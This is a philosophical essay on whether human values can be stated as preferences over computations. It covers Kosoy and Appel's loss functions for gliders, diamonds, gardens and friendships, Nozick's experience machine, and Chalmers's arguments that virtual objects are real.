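Here the valued program takes the states of a patch of cells and returns the state of the central cell t steps later. In the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours, so the program needs a patch of 3 × 3 cells to look one step ahead and (2t + 1)² cells to look t steps ahead, which is 81 cells for four steps.

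A piece of the grid's history counts as real if it includes all the earlier cells that its later cells depend on, and if the state of the world determines that the program returns the recorded states. The loss is calculated from the best real piece, assuming the worst about everything outside it. For an agent that wants gliders, the worst case is that there are no gliders outside that piece. The definition doesn't refer to the agent, so a glider is worth the same whether or not the agent exists.

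Taken literally, this definition makes it hard to want more than one of something. The program receives the states of a patch of cells but not its location. Once the world has computed the flight of one glider, the same outputs are enough to make an identical glider real anywhere else on the grid. The best real piece of history can therefore contain any number of copies, spaced so that they never collide. An agent that counts gliders gains nothing from a second one that moves the same way. This fits Kosoy's view that the number of copies of a computation is not well defined, but it means someone who wants a hundred rose bushes would have to want a hundred different ones.

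### Diamonds and the physics that defines them

A theory of physics, much like a cellular automaton, has states and a rule for how they change. To express a wish for diamonds, one picks a theory in which "diamond" has a definite meaning and values the program that simulates that theory. A history that contains diamonds is real if the world runs the simulation of that history from the corresponding starting conditions, and the best real history again sets the loss. Kosoy described the paperclip maximizer to Filan in the same way. It needs a model of physics in which one can define paperclips, and it wants the world to run simulations with many paperclips.

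The agent's loss function therefore contains a fixed theory that defines diamonds, while its beliefs cover the theories that might describe the actual world. It revises its confidence in those theories as evidence comes in. An agent could define diamonds using the quantum mechanics of slow-moving particles, learn that quantum field theory is more accurate, and continue to want diamonds, so long as the world that quantum field theory describes still runs the simulation of the older theory.

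That last condition is demanding, because the definitions require the world to determine the program's exact output. Suppose T predicts that a watered garden blooms, but a late frost kills the real one. The flower bed would be dead whatever T's output was, so by Kosoy and Appel's test the physical garden isn't running T on that input. The frost doesn't affect a computer that runs T. So if T is slightly wrong about real gardens, the simulation can get a loss of 0 while the physical garden gets a loss of 1, which would be strange for someone who wanted a real garden.

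Including frosts among nature's possible actions can reduce this problem. Kosoy and Appel also allow for incomplete theories, using Knightian uncertainty for whatever the theory leaves unspecified. One could instead value a program with coarser outputs, such as whether a rose is taller than a metre, since small errors would rarely change them. But these measures only help with departures that whoever wrote the theory allowed for, and many things happen in real gardens that nobody expected.

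### What Kosoy and Appel leave open

The largest gap concerns stochastic theories, which give only probabilities for what happens next. Kosoy and Appel say they are not sure what to do when such a theory defines the valued thing, and they leave this as an open problem.

Many everyday theories are stochastic. A seed packet, for example, may list a germination rate of 80%. If a program represents this by returning the number 0.8, the world can determine that output without any seed sprouting. If the program instead takes a list of random numbers as part of its input, each list leads to one definite history, but a computer could run the program on every possible list. The luckiest history would then be real along with all the others, and under the best-history rule it alone would set the loss. Neither approach captures what a gardener means by wanting good odds.

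Whether diamonds fall into this gap depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics. Its wave equation is deterministic, but the theory gives only probabilities for measurement results. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that she had preliminary work on quantum mechanics in which each measurable quantity has its usual probabilities, with complete Knightian uncertainty about the correlations between different quantities. That work concerns what an agent believes about the universe, which is a separate problem from defining a valued thing in a stochastic theory.

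The best-history rule is also less firmly established than the monotonicity principle. Kosoy and Appel call their definition for selfish agents somewhat arbitrary, but say that the principle is not. Other rules also satisfy the principle. For example, an agent could assign each distinct real history a benefit of zero or more and add up the benefits, in which case two different gardens would be better than one. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* says in a footnote that monotonicity had limited the original theory to agents concerned only with their best-off copy. This is true of the definitions Kosoy and Appel wrote down, but the principle itself also allows the adding-up rule. It does exclude averaging over copies, because an extra copy with a bad life would raise the average loss. The 2025 version of the theory drops the principle and so allows many more rules.

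### Friends and societies

People also care about each other. Kosoy told Filan that an agent can value programs that represent other people, or "a program which represents society as a whole". Such a program would contain many people and their interactions, and the agent would want the universe to run it with the features the agent prefers in a society.

Kosoy and Appel think human preferences are not substantially different from a preference for diamonds. They say most of what people value is defined in terms of people and social interactions, so one can imagine a loss function based on a "theory of people" implicit in the human brain.

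To apply the recipe to a friendship, we can let the state consist of two minds, Ann's and Ben's, and the latest letter from each. The program computes how each responds to the other's letter and returns the new state. A history of the friendship is real if the world fixes all these responses. The ordinary loss ranks histories by how good they are, perhaps favoring those in which Ann and Ben trust and help each other. Forging Ben's letters would usually not make a history real. Ann's responses would be real, but Ben's would be real only if the forger had in effect worked out what Ben would write.

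This is a better account of friendship than one might expect from a theory about programs, because it requires both people. However, it doesn't require that they ever meet. Suppose that Ann and Ben each correspond with a forger who happens to write exactly what the other friend would have written. The world then fixes all of Ann's and Ben's responses, and these determine the output of the joint program. The whole friendship therefore counts as real, though neither has ever heard from the other. This is extremely unlikely to happen by chance, but someone who could simulate both of them could arrange it. Many people would say that Ann and Ben had each lost something important.

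The theory of people is also much harder to find than the theory of diamonds. The brain presumably contains a rough guide to moods, motives and probable reactions, with nothing about neurons. If the valued program were this rough guide, a video game in which one simple character cheers up another might run it. If it were a full simulation of two brains, the video game probably wouldn't run it, but the program would contain far more than people know about their friends. The phrase "theory of people" could mean either, and Kosoy and Appel don't say which they intend.

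### Who supplies the theory of gardens

The same question arises for gardens. The two-state T is an extreme case, since a single line of code can run it and so score as well as acres of roses. Anyone who finds this ridiculous can use a more detailed T, with stems, roots, soil chemistry or individual cells. Each added detail rules out some simpler simulations. The recipe works with any of these programs but doesn't determine which one to use, so whoever writes T decides how much detail a garden must have.

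Kosoy and Appel discuss a similar choice for diamonds. One could define a diamond in classical physics by its physical or chemical properties, or in quantum mechanics by its molecular structure. The two definitions might pick out the same stones in our universe but different ones in another. They compare this to Twin Earth, the philosopher Hilary Putnam's imaginary planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. They think there is no single right choice of theory and that the choice is a matter of definition.

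That is a reasonable answer for a mathematician who needs an example. It works less well for an AI that acts on someone's wishes, because computers can create cases in our own world where the definitions disagree. Suppose that one definition of a garden refers to how plants look and grow, and another to living cells. A garden planted with a spade meets both. But a programmer can write a simulation that calculates the height and colour of every rose without calculating any cells, and it will score 0 on one definition and 1 on the other. The choice of definition then determines whether the person gets what they wanted.

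One could try to take the definition from the person, which is roughly what Kosoy's Physicalist Superimitation aims to do. But a gardener who has never thought about simulations may have no settled view on whether a garden needs cells, so the AI would have no definition to find. A cautious option is to calculate the loss under each plausible definition and use the highest, so that only a garden that satisfies all of them scores 0. Another is to average the losses, which gives partial credit to a simulation without cells. Both options respect the monotonicity principle, but both need a list of plausible definitions, and averaging also needs weights for them.

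Kosoy and Appel list uncertainty about the loss function among the topics that still need formal work. This uncertainty would add another variable to an agent's hypotheses, and they say we don't yet understand how the bridge transform should act on that variable.

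## The case that contact with the actual world matters

A sufficiently detailed simulation can satisfy any definition of a garden that a programmer can write down. Some people would still reject it because they want to live among actual things and people. The best-known argument that contact with the actual world matters comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. He aimed it at the view that only experiences matter, so its implications for computationalism about value are not obvious.

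### Nozick's machines

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asked readers to imagine that neuropsychologists could give a person any experience by stimulating the brain. The person would float in a tank with electrodes attached, believing that they were really writing a great novel or making a friend. Users would choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, coming out briefly between periods to choose the next set. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would have to stay outside to look after others. Nozick thought that most of us would still refuse to plug in for life.

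Nozick gave three reasons not to plug into the experience machine. First, people want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, and Nozick thought there would be no answer to whether someone who had spent a long time in the machine was brave, kind or witty. Third, the machine confines its users to a reality that people have made, whereas many people want to be open to something deeper. He noted that some people defend psychoactive drugs as a way to reach a deeper reality, while others dismiss them as small experience machines.

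Nozick then imagined other machines that would supply what the experience machine lacked. A transformation machine would turn its users into whatever sort of person they wanted to be. Nozick thought that people still wouldn't want to enter the experience machine, even if they could first use the transformation machine to become brave and kind. A result machine would produce in the world any result its user would have produced. He was most disturbed that these machines would live our lives for us. He tentatively suggested that we want to live our own lives in contact with reality.

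In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick returned to the case and asked more precisely whether a life on the machine would be the very best life, or tie for best. He granted that inner experiences matter, since we also wouldn't plug into a machine that anesthetized us, but denied that they are all that matters. He also described a man whose happiness depends on deceptions he never detects. His friends and critics only pretend to admire his art, his partner has secret affairs, and his children detest him. Few parents would wish such a life on a child. The man enjoys his partner's faithfulness because he thinks it is real, and he wants it to be real.

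Nozick added that a connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. His objection to the machine was therefore not simply that it frustrates a desire.

### What the argument refutes

Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, a survey of the debate, states the argument in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Plugging in would not be best for a person.
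2. Hedonism implies that plugging in would be best for a person.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

Hedonism here is a theory of well-being, meaning how well a life goes for the person who lives it. *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016) defines it as the view that any two beings who felt the same pleasures and pains must have been equally well off in every respect. Rivera-López (1998), in *What Does Nozick's Experience Machine Argument Really Prove?*, points out that a conclusive version of the experience machine argument would count against every theory on which only a subjective mental state has value, not just hedonism. In terms of loss functions, it would count against any loss function whose domain is experiences.

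According to Bramble, Nozick doesn't argue for the first premise. He expects readers to find it obvious, and his question about whether they would plug in is meant only to bring out that intuition. The philosopher Fred Feldman reads the 1974 passage as a claim about what people care about, not what is good for them. This more modest reading is enough for someone who has to write down human values for an AI. If people care about more than their experiences, a loss function over experiences can't express what they care about.

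Asking people whether they would plug into an experience machine brings in distractions, such as the fear that it might break down. Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, avoids these by comparing two lives that contain the same experiences. As Weijers and Nicholls (2018) describe the comparison in *Freebie Problem*, A and B differ in that B is in an experience machine, and nobody cares about B or depends on him. If A is better off, hedonism is false, because it gives both lives the same value. Lin thinks this gives some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't decisively refute it, a more modest conclusion than Nozick's admirers usually draw.

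Lin's method can test any proposed domain for values. The method is to find two worlds that agree in everything the loss function takes as input, and ask whether one is better. To test computationalism about value, the two worlds would have to run the same computations. The lives of A and B don't meet this condition, because A's friends think about what A tells them, while B's machine only plays back the experience of having friends.

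### Which reasons a computationalist can keep

Nozick's machine is therefore much like the painted garden, because nothing in it computes how a friend would respond to a joke or how a rose would grow. Someone who values those computations has good reason to refuse the machine, and can accept Nozick's first premise without giving up computationalism.

The wish to actually do things can mostly be expressed as a preference over computations. Suppose that someone in an experience machine composes a novel sentence by sentence, and the machine supplies only the sight of the page. Her own mind has written the novel, just as it would have outside the machine. If the machine instead supplies finished sentences, along with the feeling of having thought of them, she has written nothing. A computationalist can distinguish these cases because different programs run in each. But a computationalist can't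 express a wish to act on one particular physical object. A climber who wants to stand on the actual Everest would have to accept a sufficiently detailed simulated ascent as equally good.

Much the same is true of being a certain sort of person. One can treat courage as a pattern in how someone's program responds to apparent danger. If an experience machine dictates the user's choices as well as the surroundings, the user shows no courage. Nozick seems to have had such a machine in mind, since he wrote in 1989 that its user would not make any choices. But Bramble points out that a machine could improve the options a user appears to have and still let the user choose. That user could be brave or cowardly in the tank, so Nozick's claim that there is no fact about what such a person is like would be too strong. Computationalism still can't preserve the wish to be a creature of flesh and blood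 if a simulated body wouldn't satisfy it.

The wish for a deeper reality combines two desires. The first is to deal with a world that nobody designed. A computationalist can share this desire, because programs can have consequences that nobody planned. For example, the rule of the Game of Life fits in a few lines, but people are still finding new patterns in it. The second is to deal with the base level, the physical world that isn't running inside a simulation. A computationalist can't value this for its own sake.

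To produce what its user would have produced, the result machine may have to work out what the user would have done. If it does so exactly, then by Kosoy's test the world runs the user's program in every situation the machine works out. A computationalist would then have to say that the user is living an active life through the machine, even though the body in the tank does nothing. Nozick's complaint that the machine lives the user's life for him would apply only to machines that reach the result by a shortcut. This seems to give up much of what Nozick wanted to protect.

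### Machines with and without other people

Nozick's description leaves open how much of the simulated world exists. One philosopher, in an essay defending people who care about contact with reality, argues that the answer depends on whether anyone else in the simulated world is conscious, how wrong the user is about that world and about the world outside it, and whether the user knows about the machine.

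To isolate what people object to, he makes the machine as bleak as possible. The user is alone, and the other "people" are crude data structures that vanish when the user looks away. The machine tampers with the user's judgement so that they seem convincing. A physicist in this machine spends her life on a grand theory, but her data come from a particle collider that the machine never actually simulated. A mathematician believes he is proving one theorem after another, but his proofs are gibberish.

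A computationalist can say what is missing in each case. The world doesn't run the program of the partner the user loves, and it doesn't run the collisions the physicist thinks she is studying. The mathematician's case is even simpler to explain. Kosoy and Appel's loss function takes the true outputs of programs as input, and a program that checks proofs would reject his proof.

The essay itself says that a simulated world with real friends and discoveries is very different from being blissfully deluded alone, and that the choice is not between digital and physical worlds. The writer Julian Sanchez likewise finds that many objections to the experience machine don't seem to apply to the Matrix, the shared simulation in the film. Much of what people want from contact with reality is contact with other minds and with facts that don't depend on their beliefs, and a simulation can supply both.

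But some wishes for the truth are harder to express as preferences over computations. The essay also describes a metaphysician in the machine who devotes her career to arguing that she isn't in a simulation. To capture her wish to be right, a loss function would have to be lower when no simulator's program is running. The 2021 theory rules this out because the monotonicity principle doesn't allow an extra running program to make an outcome worse.

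### The stronger view

A person's values threaten computationalism only if that person thinks a fully run simulated world, with conscious inhabitants and plants that grow unseen, would still lack something worth having. Nozick held at least part of this view. In 1989 he imagined an experience machine that gives everyone a coordinated piece of the same illusion while they all float in one tank. He thought this might be less objectionable than being alone in an illusion, but still objectionable, because people want their world to be both shared and actual.

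The Rotman Institute of Philosophy has published a discussion of "reality preference", the claim that reality is intrinsically preferable to illusion. One can express this preference as a discount *c*, between 0 and 1, on goods that a simulation delivers. The table below applies the discount to a person who wants friends, with losses running from 0 to 1.

| World | Loss over experiences | Loss over computations | Loss with an illusion cost |
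|---|---|---|---|
| Experience machine with cut-outs | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fully run simulation with conscious friends | 0 | 0 | *c* |
| Physical world with the same friends | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows describe the pair of worlds that Lin's method needs, provided that both run the same computations in every respect that matters to the person. If they do, and the physical world is still better, computationalism about value is false.

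This premise is less compelling than the one in the argument against hedonism. Nozick's deceived husband wants a faithful partner and children who love him, and the full simulation could contain both, so his wishes about them would come true. His case is the most persuasive example that experiences aren't enough, but it gives little support to the stronger view. The remaining support is the intuition that actuality matters for its own sake. People who have this intuition often feel it strongly, but Nozick offers no independent argument for it.

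It is also unclear what the extra contact would be. The philosopher who wrote of the cardboard cut-outs raises this doubt about his own position. He may be right that there is milk in his fridge, but the milk is fundamentally some strange quantum object, and his mind holds only images of it and predictions about it. If contact with reality means representing things accurately and responding to them, someone who knowingly lives in a simulation can have it too. (David Chalmers addresses the separate question of whether simulated milk is real in his work on virtual worlds.) If contact means something closer to communion, as in love or religious experience, he admits that he can't say what it is. A person can value something without being able to analyse it, but it is hard to judge what a simulation lacks without a clearer account of what contact with the base level adds.

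### Caring for one's own body

*Questioning Computationalism*, an essay on computational theories of mind, reports an argument by a researcher named Sahil that gives a more definite answer. The argument concerns what a simulated person's thoughts refer to.

Sahil imagines a person lying in bed who adjusts the blankets and the window to stay at a comfortable temperature. Without the person's knowledge, an alien superintelligence scans the room down to its molecules and starts a perfect simulation of it. The simulated person will cease to function if the alien computer gets too hot, but knows nothing of this and goes on adjusting simulated blankets. The person's thoughts about temperature now refer to simulated temperature, and not to the computer's temperature, on which their survival depends. Sahil concludes that being able to run on any substrate has a drawback, because it cuts the ties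 between a mind and the particular substrate that keeps it going.

The essay's author replies that the problem seems easy to fix by telling the simulated person about the computer. Sahil answers that the simulation would then no longer match the original, so it would no longer be perfect. But if nobody tells the simulated person, they can't look after the hardware. The same dilemma arises for someone with tiny computers in place of neurons. The computers may need different maintenance, and an MRI scan that was harmless before might damage them. Sahil accepts that a simulated person could come to look after the new substrate, but expects this to be harder than the author does.

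One reader of the essay objected that simulated temperature has all the effects that matter within the simulation. If the simulated cells behave like real ones, the simulated person will shiver, and will die within the simulation if the room gets too cold. This is correct about events inside the simulation, but the simulation still depends on the physical temperature of the alien computer, which could overheat.

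Sahil's argument is a weaker objection to computationalism about value than it might seem. A computationalist who wants a person's program to keep running has reason to want the computer to stay cool. The hardware matters as a means, so an agent with values over computations still has to learn about whatever runs them. The argument does show that a perfect copy of a person's habits may lack the person's ability to stay alive. The stronger view also requires that people care about their physical bodies for their own sake, and would lose something if their program moved safely to other hardware. Some people surely do feel this way, but the story about the alien computer gives no further reason to.

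### Whether the intuition can be explained away

Nozick's argument once had such a strong reputation that, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, ethics manuals routinely used it to present hedonism as surely false. Hedonists have since argued that the intuition behind it is poor evidence. (Surveys have also shown that people's answers vary with the wording, as *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports.)

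Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, accepts that people care about more than happiness but denies that this settles what is good for them. He imagines a world in which tobacco companies have made cigarettes so addictive that nearly everyone wants to smoke for its own sake. The smokers get no pleasure from it and refuse a cure. Their desire to smoke does not seem to make smoking good for them. Silverstein also suspects that our reaction to the experience machine mixes several kinds of value. Life in the machine may be ugly, or unworthy of a human being, and still go well for the person living it.

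He then explains this reaction by arguing, drawing on the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, that happiness reinforces whatever desires lead to it. People repeatedly find that deception ends in suffering, so they come to want the truth, eventually for its own sake. They also find that chasing happiness directly tends not to work, which weakens the desire for happiness alone. This training serves them well in ordinary life, but the experience machine is a rare case in which losing touch with reality would bring lasting happiness, and Silverstein thinks we shouldn't trust our trained reactions there. He also takes the central role of happiness in forming our desires as evidence that hedonism is true.

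Roger Crisp's *Reasons and the Good* (2006) offers an evolutionary explanation, which Bramble describes, for why we value honesty and accomplishment. Early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive and understood their surroundings better. Those who thought accomplishment mattered in itself probably became better hunters, and their groups rewarded them with food and status. We may have inherited these attitudes because they were useful, whether or not they are correct.

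Bramble asks how these explanations work in detail. A person might learn to want contact with reality, but this doesn't yet explain why such contact seems good for other people too. He also asks which intuitions about well-being couldn't be explained away in the same way, since any theory of well-being has to rely on some of them. He finds it obvious that plugging in isn't best, though he doubts that he has the desires Silverstein and Crisp describe. Lin adds that the psychological story wouldn't support hedonism even if it were true. Even if we hold our values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, it doesn't follow that reproduction is the only thing worth having.

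These replies to Silverstein seem strong, but the question about loss functions doesn't depend on them. Silverstein grants that people care about more than their experiences, so experiences are too narrow a domain for stating what people value, even if satisfying those values would not always be good for them. The dispute matters more if an AI's job is to make people's lives go well, because Silverstein's hedonist could then recommend the tank to someone who would hate the idea.

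His point about unusual cases may count more against the stronger view. Until recently, every fake friend or fake garden people encountered was shallow, and anyone who looked closely enough could find what it lacked. Nobody had to choose between a physical friend and an equally thoughtful one that ran on a computer. A computationalist can therefore argue that people learned to want what the fakes were missing, and that they dislike full simulations out of a habit formed in cases where it made sense. But the same history doesn't support the claim that people wanted computations all along. Real friends have always been both physical and thoughtful, so a person's past wish for a real friend fits either view.

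## The case that virtual things are real things

Someone who refuses a simulated garden because they want real plants is assuming that a simulation can't contain any. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued against this assumption since 2003. He holds that if we have always lived in a simulation, our trees and tables are still real, and that the objects people encounter through a virtual reality headset exist and have effects. If he is right, wanting real things is not in itself a reason to avoid a simulation. That would not settle whether a virtual garden on somebody's computer is as good as a physical one.

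### Tables made of bits

In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers (2003) considers a mind that has spent its whole life connected to a computer simulation of a world. He thinks most of this mind's beliefs are true, although most people's first reaction is that it is wrong about nearly everything, since it believes it has a body and is sitting at a desk. He breaks the hypothesis that we are in this position into three claims: that physical processes consist of computations at a level below quarks and electrons, that beings outside our space and time created the world, and that our minds lie outside physical space but exchange signals with it.

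None of these three claims would mean that tables don't exist. If physicists found computations underneath electrons, they would have learned what electrons are made of, and we would go on believing in electrons. Many religious people accept the second claim, that the physical world was created, and Descartes accepted something like the third, that our minds are outside it. They didn't have to conclude that they had no hands. If we add that the creators designed the computations as a simulation, the three claims together describe life in the Matrix. Chalmers concludes that people in the Matrix have tables, which are made of bits.

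This conclusion depends on a view about physics, which Chalmers developed in his book *Reality+* (2022) and summarizes in *Précis of Reality+*. He thinks that physics describes structure, which here means roughly the pattern of causes and effects. Physicists can say how photons move and what emits or absorbs them, and Chalmers takes a photon to be whatever plays that role. In a simulation of our universe, something digital plays it. His argument is:

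1. Our physical theories are theories about structure.
2. If our universe is not a simulation, our physical theories are true.
3. A simulation of our universe would have the same structure.
4. Therefore, if we live in such a simulation, our physical theories are still true.

In *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024), Chalmers answers two critics who deny that the objects in a lifelong simulation would be real. One of them, Terry Horgan, holds that experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties, which simulated objects lack, so people in a simulation would be wrong about where everything is. Chalmers replies that the space of modern physics isn't the fixed Euclidean container we seem to see either, yet we don't conclude from relativity theory that nobody is six feet tall.

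Christopher Peacocke objects to Chalmers's structuralism itself. He imagines a flat world in which sounds affect each other only if they are close in pitch. Pitch then limits which sounds can interact, as a third spatial dimension would, but it doesn't seem to be one. Chalmers thinks that if our own world turned out to be like this, and pitch also caused our experiences of location along the third dimension, we would say we had discovered what the third dimension is. He is less sure what to say if pitch has no such effect on experience.

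Chalmers also says in the 2003 paper that a simulation underlies real physical objects only if it is connected to someone's experiences in the right way, and that an isolated one is "simply a simulation". But observers make no difference in Kosoy and Appel's theory. If a computer simulates a forest with no inhabitants or visitors, their loss function can give it full credit, but by Chalmers's 2003 condition it isn't a real forest.

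### A virtual rose is not a rose

Chalmers's argument about lifelong simulations is partly about what words refer to. He thinks our word "hand" refers to hands as they are in the world where we have lived, so hands are made of bits if that world is a simulation, and virtual hands are not hands if it isn't. He also imagines having been connected to a simulation only yesterday and now believing he is in a casino in Las Vegas. This belief is false, because his idea of Las Vegas comes from the world outside the simulation.

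The same reasoning applies to gardens. A woman who has always lived in a simulation and wants roses gets what she wants when simulated roses bloom. But if a woman who grew up among physical plants wants roses, her word refers to those plants, and a virtual garden has none. So even if a lifelong simulation contains real gardens, it doesn't follow that a virtual garden built inside our world is as good as a physical one. The account of meaning that supports calling the simulated gardens real also implies that a virtual garden doesn't give the second woman what she asked for. A defender of the virtual garden has to argue that what she got instead is just as valuable.

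In 1980, while arguing that running a program isn't enough for understanding, the philosopher John Searle observed that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. Chalmers can agree. In 2003 he answered the objection that simulation is not reality by saying that his argument doesn't assume it is. He relies on two narrower principles. The first is that any computation detailed enough to simulate physics could turn out to underlie real physical processes. The second is that if it could, it doesn't matter how the computation is implemented or whether someone designed it as a simulation. On this account, a simulated storm soaks the people who have always lived in the simulation, because their rain and their skin are both made of bits, but the programmer stays dry, and the virtual rain is not what the programmer's language calls "rain".

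In *The Virtual and the Real*, Chalmers (2018) argues that virtual objects are real. He discusses the temporary and imperfect virtual worlds that people can enter today, and notes that a computer version of something is only sometimes a thing of that kind. A virtual kitten is presumably not a kitten, but a virtual library is a library, and a virtual calculator is a calculator if it reproduces how a calculator works and not just how it looks.

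Redness is more like the kitten. A red rose is red because it normally causes experiences of red in people who look at it. The data behind a virtual rose sits in a circuit, and people who look at the circuit won't see anything red. But the data does cause experiences of red in people who view the rose through a headset, so Chalmers calls the rose virtually red.

Under this distinction, a wish for a calculation or a library can be expressed as a preference over computations, because the computer version is the real thing. The same may be true of friendship. In the 2003 paper, Chalmers says that people in a simulation have friends in our ordinary sense of the word, provided that the friends are conscious. This reasoning doesn't extend to kittens and gardens, because the virtual versions aren't kittens or gardens. A computationalist about value has to either treat every valued thing like the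 library or explain why that difference doesn't matter.

Ordinary virtual gardens also leave things out. Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, objects that virtual worlds always implement only selected parts of their source material, even when they contain a very detailed car. Champagne (2026), in *The Virtual isn't Real*, likewise complains that Chalmers reasons from simulations that are perfect and permanent. The structuralist argument requires a simulation to have the same structure as the original, so it doesn't show that virtual roses are real if the program calculates the height of each rose but none of its cells.

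### Whether virtual objects are fictions

According to Chalmers, most philosophers who have written about virtual worlds regard them as fictional, like Tolkien's Middle-earth. Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman defended such a view against him in 2019, drawing on Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. On this view, what the computer produces is a prop, like a stick used as a sword in a children's game.

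Chalmers's main argument against fictionalism is that virtual objects affect users and each other, and only digital objects, such as data structures on a server, really have these effects. He concludes that virtual objects are digital objects, which exist. He admits that this argument isn't decisive, because a fictionalist can say that a virtual sword has causal powers only in the sense that Gandalf does. In *The Virtual as the Digital*, his reply to seven commentaries, including McDonnell and Wildman's, he kept his view and said more about what digital objects and data structures are.

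Koch, in *Chalmers on virtual reality*, argues that the causal argument would also support false conclusions. Suppose two people dress up as Gandalf and Frodo and act out a scene in which Gandalf saves Frodo's life. The actors really have the causal powers on display, but it doesn't follow that one of them is Gandalf. Koch then applies the five marks of reality that Chalmers lists in *Reality+*. The table below adapts the comparison to roses.

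| Mark of reality | Rose in a lifelong simulation | Rose in a headset | Actor playing Gandalf |
|---|---|---|---|
| It exists | yes | yes | yes |
| It has causal powers | yes | yes | yes |
| It doesn't depend on anyone's mind | yes | yes | yes |
| It is roughly as people believe it to be | yes | yes, if the user knows it is virtual | yes, if the spectator knows it is an act |
| It is a genuine member of its kind | yes | no | no |

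The last two columns match, although everyone agrees that the actor's scene involves a fiction. In *Reality+*, Chalmers accepts that virtual objects in our world usually lack the fifth mark and calls the result "80% realism". He thinks video games involve fictions because they are role-playing games, not because they are virtual. Two people chatting through their avatars in the virtual world Second Life are really talking. Koch agrees that the conversation is real, but adds a beach café and a waiter who serves coffee to the example, and says these are fictional.

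Koch seems right that existing and having effects don't make something more than a prop. But the dispute matters less for the gardener than one might expect, since both philosophers agree that a virtual Coke isn't a genuine Coke, and the same presumably goes for roses. It also matters less for Kosoy and Appel, because a fictionalist can accept that a computer is running the program of a garden's growth, which is all the loss function requires.

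### What a virtual life may lack

Chalmers argues in the *Précis* that people can live good lives in virtual worlds, whether or not they can in Nozick's experience machine. He bases this on the reality of simulated things and on considerations of autonomy. By his definition a virtual world is interactive, so what its users do changes what happens there. Users of Nozick's machine only receive experiences they chose in advance, and they believe those experiences are real, whereas people wearing headsets usually know they are in a virtual world.

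His argument about value compares an ordinary life, a life on a newly terraformed planet (one that engineers have made habitable), and a life in a virtual world about as complex as ordinary reality. He claims that the virtual life is roughly as valuable as the terraformed one, and that the terraformed life is roughly as valuable as the ordinary one. He concludes that the virtual life is roughly as valuable as the ordinary one.

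The terraformed planet is artificial and new, like a virtual world. If a life there can be good, then being artificial and new can't be what makes virtual life bad. But the planet has soil, so a gardener who insists on physical plants could be happy there and still reject the first step of the argument, which assumes that the difference between soil and bits matters little.

Chalmers claims only that a simulated life is roughly as good as an unsimulated one. In 2024 he wrote that an unsimulated world may gain some value from nature, from being fundamental or from something else. He also requires the two worlds to have corresponding minds. The philosopher Grace Helton had argued that many simulations might contain only one conscious person, perhaps because this would use fewer resources or be more ethical, and that such a life would be very bad. Chalmers agrees that it would be bad, but thinks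 the main loss would be the other minds themselves, rather than knowledge of them. In his view, if your friends are conscious and you believe it without good evidence, that is only a little worse than knowing it, and far better than having friends who feel nothing.

He adds that the value of a life need not come mainly from other people, and mentions gardeners, mathematicians and explorers. A mathematician could presumably find most of what she cares about in a simulation. Whether a gardener could is less clear, and may depend on how much of her pleasure comes from watching things grow and how much from the plants being alive.

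### Whether a simulated friend would feel anything

Chalmers's structuralism covers the physical world but not consciousness, which he thinks no description of functions can fully capture. So even if a simulated table is a table, we need a further argument to show that a simulated friend is conscious. The usual argument appeals to substrate independence, the claim that a mind could run on something other than a brain. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) doubts that there is much substrate independence.

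Godfrey-Smith first questions the perfect simulation of a brain, on which Chalmers relies. Timing matters in brains, and any change of material will shift it slightly. If a process takes a millisecond longer, the brain is working a little differently, and Godfrey-Smith sees no reason to assume that the experience stays the same. This also weakens the argument that a person's neurons could be replaced one at a time with artificial parts without anyone noticing. That argument works only if behaviour stays exactly the same, but he expects small differences at first and larger ones as the replacements add up.

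Drawing on Bruno van Swinderen's work on fly brains, Godfrey-Smith suspects that experience needs the right kind of physical process. Brains have both electrical spikes that pass from neuron to neuron and large-scale electrical oscillations, and the two affect each other. Exactly when a neuron fires can determine which group of neurons it is working with. Godfrey-Smith argues that a computer can't reproduce this by rapidly writing numbers into memory, because that only represents the oscillations. He grants that this picture of the brain might be wrong, and claims only that we lack good reasons to believe in substrate independence.

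If he is right, this is a serious problem for anyone who wants to state the value of friendship in terms of computations. Kosoy and Appel's test is whether the world fixes a program's outputs, and numbers in a computer's memory can do that, even if the computer takes an hour to work out a tenth of a second of brain activity. In that case, their loss function would give full credit for a friend who felt nothing.

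Chalmers said in 2024 that he thinks the laws of nature rule out a being that is functionally identical to a person but not conscious, though he can't be certain. This doesn't fully answer Godfrey-Smith, who thinks a computer would only be functionally similar to a brain. But Godfrey-Smith's argument doesn't apply to roses, and he sets aside the question of whether simulated tables are real.

### What this lends to computationalism about value

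Chalmers gives computationalists a good reply to anyone who values only what exists at the base level of reality. Suppose we learned that our universe is a simulation. A gardener who cared only about base-level soil would have to conclude that she had never had a garden and that her years of digging had been for nothing. Chalmers would tell her that her roses had always been real and that she had now learned what they are made of. Most people would probably come to agree with him. Kosoy expresses much the same attitude when she says it shouldn't matter to her whether trees consist of quarks or strings.

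But a loss function over computations must assign the two gardens exactly the same loss if they run the same computations. Suppose nature adds a little value for some person, so that the physical garden has a loss of 0 and the simulated one a loss of 0.02. If making the physical garden adds 0.01 more loss than making the simulated one, she should still choose the physical garden, because its total loss is lower. Chalmers's claim that the two are "roughly" as good allows this choice. Computationalism rules it out, because an agent whose loss function treats the gardens as equal would choose the simulation to avoid the extra 0.01.

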